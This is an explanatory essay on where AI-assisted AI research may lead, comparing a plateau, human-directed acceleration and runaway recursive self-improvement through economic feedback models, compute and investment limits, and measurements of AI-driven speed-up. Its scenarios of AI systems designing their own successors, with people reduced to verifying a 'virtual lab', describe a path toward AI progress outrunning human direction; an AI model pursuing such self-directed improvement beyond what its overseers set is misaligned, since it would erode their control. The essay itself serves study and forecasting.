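# Where AI-assisted AI research leads: plateau, human-directed acceleration or runaway improvement

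## The AI research loop and its three proposed endpoints

AI companies now use their AI systems to help build improved ones, which then help build their own successors. People who study this cycle, called the AI research loop, disagree about where it leads. Some expect a plateau, in which AI capabilities stop rising, or rise ever more slowly, while existing systems spread through the economy. Others expect human-directed acceleration, in which AI does most of the research and progress compounds, but people still choose the directions and judge the results. A third group expects runaway improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development and each advance speeds up the next.

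Hardly anyone disputes that the loop exists. In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on it with researchers from AI companies, government and universities. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), concluded that frontier companies (the ones with the most capable models) already use their best models to develop better ones, often before releasing them to the public. To some observers this looks like the start of a self-improving process, while others consider it about as dramatic as replacing paper with spreadsheets.

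### How a frontier model is made

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the long first phase, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and each error shifts the numbers slightly. A second phase, post-training, uses examples and graded exercises to teach the model to follow instructions and write working programs. Staff then test the model for dangerous behaviour and measure its abilities with standard tests called benchmarks.

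Most of the work comes before the big training run. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking what to try next. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to write the code that assembles the mix, train several small models on it, watch the runs for crashes and compare the scores. Someone then has to decide whether the gain is real and would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

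AI systems now contribute to most of these steps, but very unevenly. They have gone furthest in coding, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Toner and colleagues describe how models also filter training data and grade other models' answers, jobs that once took human judgement. One employee of a frontier company told their workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, more than he could have built by hand. These environments are simulated exercises in which a model practises a task and receives a score.

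AI systems have also helped train other models. OpenAI has said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, with people involved, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*. A research system called A-Evolve-Training tested training techniques on a mid-sized language model over four rounds, using each round's results to change its approach to the next. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the resulting benchmark gain as modest.

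In the research loop, AI remains weakest at research judgement, the ability to tell which problems, experiments and results matter. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing goals. In an April 2026 safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

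METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reached much the same conclusion after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that researchers there mostly use the models as assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

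### Compute, time horizon, capability index and uplift

Compute, or computing power, is divided into three kinds by use. In the example of the mathematics data, the small trial models use experimental compute, and training the final, full-sized model uses training compute. Answering questions and writing code with the finished model uses inference compute. Experiments take a surprisingly large share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. So an AI system that designs experiments quickly may still have to wait for chips to run them on.

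Progress can also come from better algorithmic efficiency, which means training a system to a given level of capability with less compute. According to a figure used by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On software tasks, Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The model itself may finish a 12-hour task much sooner. With a 50% horizon, it fails at half of the tasks of that length, which is a serious limitation if nobody checks the work.

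The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It can keep tracking progress after models approach the maximum score on a single test. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, and a test can't distinguish between models once they reach its maximum. If a company's best score on the index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, its progress has doubled in speed by this measure.

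Uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher or engineer produces. A programmer who uses them to finish a four-week job in one week has an uplift of four. Individual uplift can differ greatly from the speed-up of the whole company. In October 2026, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model estimated their own uplift at about 12, while METR judged that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up is not the same as the firm's.

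### An argument from 1965 and a phrase with three meanings

The idea of runaway improvement is much older than language models. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described it in 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

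Most of Good's argument holds up. A machine that beats every person at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is too strong, because an explosion also depends on how much better the new machine is and how long it takes to design. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010, in a passage that Cunningham (2026) reproduces in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. His proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Someone who doubts that thesis can accept the rest of Good's argument and still expect no explosion. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection, since new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may hit a bottleneck.

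Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, later popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in work from 2001 and 2008, and may well have coined it. He had in mind a "seed AI", a program designed from the outset to understand and modify itself. In his account, the larger consequences would appear only after the program reached general intelligence.

Since then, people have come to use the phrase more loosely. METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham note that everyone uses it to mean some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models, but that people agree on nothing beyond that. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk count any such feedback. Favaro and Clark reserve the phrase for full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback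 strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which means that the doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying fixed.

Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on how it is defined. On the loosest definition it has been going on for years, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). On a definition that requires autonomy, it hasn't happened. Clark has separately described two versions: a "maximalist" one, in which an AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up at a compounding rate. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the research literature's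 vocabulary lumps together quite different ambitions.

From here on, "recursive self-improvement" refers to the autonomous kind, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human work. People may still disagree about what "without human work" covers. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that a system would also have to enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Favaro and Clark's definition is less demanding. It covers only the design and development of the model, so a system could meet it even if people still made the chips and ran the power stations.

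Self-sustaining acceleration, a term from Cunningham and colleagues, is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. An intelligence explosion, in the sense used in most of the debate, is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, in mathematical terms, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

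### The three futures in Anthropic's essay

Favaro and Clark describe three scenarios, which correspond roughly to the plateau, human-directed acceleration and runaway improvement.

In the plateau scenario, AI progress turns out to follow an S-curve and levels off. This could happen because more compute and data don't produce research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Today's systems would still spread widely and change a great deal.

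If efficiency gains keep compounding, AI does a substantial part of AI development, while people set research directions and judge results. Each person directs far more work than before. The overall pace then depends on the steps that have not sped up, such as human review of AI-written code.

With full recursive self-improvement, AI systems can build their own successors. People shift mostly to overseeing and verifying the work of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run. The pace of progress then depends on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

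Anthropic considers the stall unlikely and thinks that the evidence points towards the compounding scenario.

### Who does the work, and whether progress speeds up

These scenarios conflate two separate questions, whether people or AI systems do the research and whether progress speeds up. All four combinations of answers make sense, though more automation may usually mean faster progress.

| | Progress slows or keeps its pace | Progress speeds up |
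|---|---|---|
| People still do a necessary part of the research | AI as an ordinary research tool, with a plateau or steady growth | Human-directed acceleration |
| AI systems do all of the research | An automated laboratory whose problems get harder faster than its researchers get better | Runaway improvement |

Good's argument leaves out the lower left cell. A hypothetical laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, no human staff, and AI researchers who take 12 months to double algorithmic efficiency. The doubling makes them 1.5 times as productive, but the next one requires twice as much research because the easy discoveries are gone. It takes 16 months, and the one after that takes more than 21. Progress slows even though the research is fully automated. If the two numbers were swapped, so that each doubling made the researchers twice as productive and the next required 1.5 times as much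 research, the second doubling would take nine months and the third less than seven. With the same degree of automation, progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether the researchers' productivity grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires.

Anthropic may already fit the upper right cell. The Indian Express reports that METR measured the company's models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that they had gained points nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's best estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and human researchers were in charge throughout. METR's caveats, as listed by Infobae, include that the index covers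 tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. If the finding is even roughly right, AI progress can accelerate before AI research is fully automated.

The acceleration would not necessarily be self-sustaining. A company whose rate of progress doubles and then stays constant has accelerated only once. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the rate keeps rising while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed, and comparing growth rates before and after October 2025 can't establish that. Compounding gains can also be mistaken for self-sustaining acceleration. An efficiency that doubles every year compounds, but its growth rate never changes, so a laboratory could have compounding gains for a decade and remain in the left-hand column.

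Even which row a laboratory belongs in can be unclear. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automation from automatability, the point at which AI could make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A laboratory might pass that point but keep its human researchers because regulation requires it or because organisations change slowly. It would then belong in the upper row if classified by its staffing, but in the lower row if classified by what its systems could do.

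In Anthropic's third future, AI systems build their successors, and the pace of progress depends on compute and on the discovery of efficiencies. With plenty of both, progress runs away. But this future is defined mainly by who does the work, so it also includes a fully automated laboratory that is short of chips and finds each new efficiency harder to discover than the last. Such a laboratory could be slower than the human one it replaced.

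## How the strength of feedback decides the outcome

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition, measurable in principle, for when improvements in AI would outpace the growing difficulty of new discoveries. They start with economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of ordinary research, add AI to it one link at a time, and work out at each stage when progress would keep accelerating on its own.

### Research effort and harder discoveries

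In Jones's model, the pace of discovery depends on current research effort (L) and on the level of technology already reached (A). For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, and L is at first just human labour. With ^ marking a power, the model is:

improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster improvements come when a laboratory adds researchers all at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how past improvements affect the difficulty of finding new ones. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount of efficiency every year, so its percentage growth halves by the time efficiency doubles. The larger β is, the more quickly ideas become harder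 to find.

With a fixed number of researchers, progress accelerates only if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1% (an elasticity above 1), which requires a negative β. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors fall well short of this, as do software and AI algorithms unless there is some further feedback. Steady progress in these fields has required more and more research effort.

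Real progress is less smooth than the equation predicts. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tracked the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's efficiency rose gradually, with small fluctuations, then jumped in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. The equation's two exponents describe an average pace, so nobody could have predicted that jump from them.

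### Feeding capability back into research

Cunningham and colleagues next add AI capability as an input to new improvements, alongside human labour. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. This creates what they call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms.

The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the flow of new improvements by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the product, because a scale that doubled the first elasticity would halve the second.

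Adding the direct effect of existing efficiency (1 − β) gives the total elasticity of new improvements to algorithmic efficiency. With human labour, chips and data all fixed, there are three regimes:

- Below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress gradually fizzles out.
- At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.
- Above 1, each gain raises the growth rate, and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

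If the total elasticity stays at E, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before. In the earlier example, the total elasticity is about 0.6 for the automated laboratory whose doublings lengthened from 12 to 16 months, and about 1.4 for the version whose doublings shortened from 12 to 9 months.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently reaches a very similar threshold. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for epidemics, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. His number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1.

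In Burtsev's simplest model, extra staff or computing power speeds up progress without changing this number. A rich laboratory could therefore advance very quickly while still below the threshold, and a laboratory above it might look ordinary at first.

The number also depends on how much of the potential boost gets through testing, review and deployment. Suppose the number would be 1.5 if nothing were lost. It falls to 0.75 if half the boost gets through, and to 1.2 if 80% does. Faster human review could therefore push a laboratory over the threshold even if its models didn't improve. People can remain part of a self-amplifying process, so human-directed acceleration may be self-sustaining too.

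Even above the threshold, a gain can't help with research until the next AI model is ready. In Burtsev's model, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle, however much research the laboratory does. If that number is 1.2, the gain can grow by at most 44% a year with a six-month cycle, or roughly double in a year with a three-month cycle.

### Returns to research and ten doublings

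Much of the debate about runaway improvement uses a simpler number, r, the returns to research. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, and 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people. In Jones's model, r equals λ divided by β.

If AI does all the research and effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A can replace L in Jones's equation. Improvements per year then equal A^λ × A^(1 − β), or A^(1 + λ − β). The exponent 1 + λ − β is the total elasticity. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is when r exceeds 1.

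Each doubling of cumulative inputs takes twice as much new input as the one before. A doubling can therefore be quicker than the previous one only if output has more than doubled in the meantime (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*).

Their historical example is the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people farmed more land and invented better ways to farm it. Population growth has since slowed because richer families tend to have fewer children, not because food ran out. The feedback loop depended on people using extra output to raise more children. An AI company could similarly break its own loop by using its efficiency gains to serve more customers instead of to do more research.

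How high r must be for progress to accelerate depends heavily on the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. That assumption is reasonable if better algorithms halve the computing power needed to run a model, since the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues also include gains from smarter models, counting an improvement as one doubling if it helps research as much as doubling running efficiency would. But the chips available for experiments do not double along with the researchers. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to effective research effort, r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, whereas it only has to exceed about 0.67 if the same gain adds 1.5%.

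The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that AI does all the research, that effort rises in proportion to efficiency, and that twice the current effort produces improvements twice as fast (λ = 1). The first doubling of efficiency takes six months in each case. Ten doublings make algorithms 1,024 times as efficient.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
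|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 35% longer | About 87 months | About 321 months |
| 1 | The same length | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.5 | About 21% shorter | About three weeks | About 26 months |

The same thousandfold gain takes nearly 27 years in the first row and a little over two years in the last. If r stayed at 1.5, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 29 months, which is the mathematical sense in which capabilities could go to infinity in finite time. No physical system could grow without limit, so r must fall at some point, but we can't tell from the model when.

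Progress just below the threshold of r = 1 at first looks much like progress just above it. With r at 0.9, the second doubling takes about 6.5 months, and with r at 1.1 it takes about 5.6. That difference would be hard to detect in real data, but ten doublings take 87 months in the first case and 46 in the second. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, and they are unreliable. Erdil and colleagues warn that, in practice, often no measure of research effort explains the data much better than assuming that effort has no effect.

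### Why r below 1 is not a plateau

Progress need not stall when r is below 1, as long as companies keep adding people, chips and money, because the threshold applies to progress with those outside inputs held fixed. When research effort grows at a steady rate, Jones's model eventually gives steady exponential growth in efficiency too, at r times the growth rate of effort.

If r is 0.7 and research effort triples every year, algorithmic efficiency slightly more than doubles every year for as long as the tripling lasts. Inputs have recently grown roughly threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

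Progress slows when inputs are frozen. Suppose a human team of fixed size gets no help from AI, r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. The second doubling then takes about 16 months, the third about 43, and the fourth nearly ten years. Progress never formally stops, but most people would call that a plateau. In the fully automated laboratory from the table, which also has fixed chips, the fourth doubling takes only about 15 months. Feedback below the threshold therefore speeds up progress a lot, even though it can't prevent the slowdown.

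The other way to reach a plateau is through a ceiling, a limit on how efficient algorithms or how capable models can become. A ceiling would eventually stop progress even if inputs kept growing. Without one, progress plateaus only if inputs stop growing. If input growth slows, progress continues at a slower rate. With r at 0.7, for example, if input growth fell from tripling every year to 10% a year, efficiency would still grow at about 7% a year.

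### Loops through money, chips and other laboratories

Holding chips fixed isolates the effect of algorithms, but capable models also earn money that can buy chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the core one. In their fuller model, progress accelerates when the combined strength of the loops exceeds 1, even if the core loop is too weak by itself. A single company already has such a loop when it spends revenue from one model on computing power for the next. The larger economic loops will probably be slower, since data centres take time to finance and build.

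Davidson and colleagues distinguish feedback loops through software, chip design and chip production, and argue that their r values add up. Two loops at 0.5 and 0.7 would each fall short of 1, but together they would reach 1.2. The values are likely to be correlated, though. If extra intelligence turns out to be of little use in research, all three loops are weaker, and adding them doesn't help much.

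*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the condition for explosive growth in a network of research sectors. In its simulation, which extrapolates from recent trends in AI, full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. If those trends hold, the software feedback loop might need little automation in other sectors to produce explosive growth.

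In their review of work on AI and economic growth, the economists Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about automated research. They find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

Improvements also spread between laboratories through publications, shared software and people who change jobs. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold even if none of them crosses it alone. If two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes gains to the other with a strength of 0.4, their combined number is 1.1. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

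### Growth spurts and low ceilings

All these thresholds describe only what happens if efficiency rises a little from its current level. The elasticities may be quite different after a few doublings.

AI is likely to improve some algorithms much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and uses the sum of their compute. Its overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. Suppose each process uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. The first time AI halves the second process's compute, the total falls from 100 units to 75, and overall efficiency rises by a third. The fourth halving reduces the total from about 56 units to 53, raising efficiency by 6%. The tenth raises it by only 0.1%. AI could make each halving faster than the last and still never get the total below 50 units.

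Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. It ends when the neglected process accounts for nearly all the cost, unless AI starts improving that process too. They expect AI to help most where it can check results cheaply, such as when making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new architectures (the basic designs of neural networks), which are expensive to test.

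The same logic applies to the tasks within a research project. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people had to do the rest afterwards at their old speed, projects would finish five times as fast, and better AI would add nothing further.

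Some algorithms have little room to improve. For example, if kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip, run at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, they can improve only by a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much further.

There is some evidence that AI agents run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR estimated from interviews with the project's human contributors that each 1% of speed-up had cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

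Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the low fruit and then struggle. But the agents' results come from a single run on one task. The test also measured only the effect of spending more on the same agents, and a better model might find improvements that they missed. The results are decent evidence that running more copies of today's AI won't by itself produce an acceleration, but much weaker evidence about the next generation.

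An entire approach to AI could also have a ceiling. Burtsev models this with a scale of capability from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the approach), and progress gets harder without bound as capability nears the limit. In his reference case, the difficulty term is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at 80% of the way. If the boost from AI stayed at 5, the reproduction number at those points would be 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5, falling below 1 after 60% of the way. A major scientific advance could move the limit and start the process again.

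Davidson and colleagues likewise regard accelerating growth as one part of an S-curve. Almost everyone can agree that the curve eventually flattens, but they can still disagree about whether that happens after one more doubling or after twenty. The difference greatly affects what AI will be able to do by then.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An acceleration in algorithmic efficiency might not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that produce economic value. Only the narrow ones are needed to keep the core loop going. A company's models could keep getting better at optimising code, with each generation speeding up the next, while improving slowly at running a business or managing a building site.

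Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each efficiency gain improves them and whether that effect shrinks. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithmic efficiency is 1.3, so its growth rate rises by about 23% each time efficiency doubles. If the effect of a 1% efficiency gain on broad capabilities falls by 24% over the same doubling, their growth rate drops by about 7%, even though the AI research loop is accelerating.

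This could happen if broad capabilities need data that AI research doesn't supply. An agent can find out within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term. Narrow acceleration could still be very important, since results in mathematics and much of software are easy to check. AI might solve long-standing mathematical problems while progress stayed slow in fields where results are harder to check.

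Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is a simplification. A system built to do well on benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets models keep learning after their release. Either algorithm would ease the data shortage that had held back the broad capabilities.

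## The case for a plateau

AI progress could stall in two ways. Companies could run short of the chips, electricity, data or money they need to scale up methods that still work. Or making language models bigger could stop making them better researchers, however much anyone spent. People often believe one of these and doubt the other. The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown mainly because of cost, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system.

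### Exponentials and S-curves

Anyone who predicts a stall has to explain why the graphs don't show one. They usually answer that growth toward a ceiling looks exponential for a long time. Suppose one ability doubles every year without limit. Another follows a logistic curve, the standard S-curve. It starts at the same level and grows almost as fast at first, but it has a ceiling of 1,000, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of that ceiling it has reached.

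| Year | Doubling without limit | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

After five years the two curves differ by 3%, which is too little to detect in any real measurement of AI. Even in year seven, when the S-curve is only about three doublings below its ceiling, the gap is 11%. An unbroken trend therefore shows that no ceiling is very close, but it gives little evidence about whether there is one a few doublings away. Anthropic estimates that time horizons now double roughly every four months, so three doublings would take about a year.

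In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind think the current pace of AI progress might last until at least 2030, but that today's methods might equally reach their natural limits by then.

### Chips, electricity and money

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, and that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Together, these trends have let the compute used in the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) report in *Measuring the AI Economy* that US spending on AI compute rose by more than 140% in each of 2024 and 2025, and raw capacity by more than 200%.

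Most of that growth comes from spending. If companies spent the same amount every year, training compute would grow only as fast as hardware improved. A thousandfold increase takes about five years if compute grows fourfold a year, and about 17 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year. The researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2025 that physical limits will probably stall hardware progress, an argument that *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) discusses.

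The computing for a frontier training run already costs about $500 million, and the next generation's will cost $1 billion to $10 billion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The economist Basil Halperin argues that AI research could "run out of GDP", because productivity may grow too slowly to support ever-larger investments in it. His argument is forthcoming and is summarised in Cunningham and colleagues, which he co-wrote. If the world spent $500 billion a year on AI computing and that sum grew 2.5-fold annually, it would reach about $122 trillion after six years, roughly the output of the whole world economy. Growth in spending would have to slow well before then, unless AI made the economy grow enormously faster.

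AI has not yet caused an economy-wide boom. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. But AI companies can keep building for a few more years without a boom if they have revenue, which has grown about threefold a year, and investors who believe that growth will continue. Investors currently pay for most of the spending.

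Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, because he thinks the value of AI rises much faster than its intelligence. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* points out that he has an obvious interest in saying so. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats the matter as an open empirical question and therefore calls revenue a "singularly important metric". If revenue from larger models stops growing fast enough to pay for them, exponential growth in compute ends.

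News in November 2026 gave the pessimists some support. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI found that scaling was hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned since 2023 that similar methods and data would lead AI companies into price wars. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that this has happened, that companies still struggle to make a profit, and that even if the models improve, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. None of this shows that the technology has stopped improving, but investors could cut spending even while it keeps improving.

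A slowdown could also begin without a crash or anyone losing faith in AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that investors would rather fund several tenfold expansions, checking the returns after each, than one thousandfold expansion. Larger projects also take longer to build. If each tenfold expansion takes two years instead of one, compute grows only about 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold.

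Power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build. Some recent growth may have come from a one-off switch of existing factory capacity from other products to AI chips. Once most of that capacity is used for AI chips, further growth will require new factories. Local opposition adds to the delays and stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

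### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to estimate the timing of the effect. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows Jones's equation, with experimental compute in place of researchers. A chip shortage therefore slows both the growth of final training runs and the improvement of algorithms.

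Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues derive from this that the two growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that doubled every seven months would take 14 months to double.

They then apply OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On the old trend, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. The slowdown delays this to 2033. For 80% reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI would reach them later even on the old trend, so more of the progress towards them would have to happen during the slowdown.

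To check their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share their training methods but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. They consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

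The forecast's dates now look too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in early 2026, and if horizons double every four months, models would be able to do month-long tasks (about 160 working hours) around the middle of 2027. The model behind the forecast also assumes that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't speed up algorithmic progress without more chips, and this assumption rules out runaway improvement through software. METR's finding that growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic also counts against strict proportionality. The forecast is best read as an estimate of how much a compute slowdown would slow progress if AI researchers couldn't make up for it.

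METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that automated research would speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. Leading models are now at about that level, so the two effects may well overlap.

Ord's reasons have more to do with where recent gains came from. In February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Companies had recently improved their models by expanding reinforcement learning, which had used little compute until then. Ord thought they could expand it about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, the long first phase in which models learn to predict text, and roughly tenfold again after that. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement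 learning takes 10, the first tenfold expansion less than doubles the total, from 110 units to 200, but the second increases it more than fivefold, to 1,100.

The other recent source of gains is letting a model work for longer on each question. That raises the cost of every use, which a benchmark that ignores cost won't show. Ord thinks scaling will matter perhaps half as much as it did, though he doesn't claim that progress will halt and accepts that new ideas could revive scaling.

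He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, each halving would take more than eight years. But he also said that companies have so far halved the error once, which was enough to produce very useful systems, so a small fall in error can evidently bring a large gain in ability.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a better objection, that algorithms would improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold even if investment only kept pace with the economy. Together those would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. The weak point is the threefold figure, which comes from a period when experimental compute was growing very fast.

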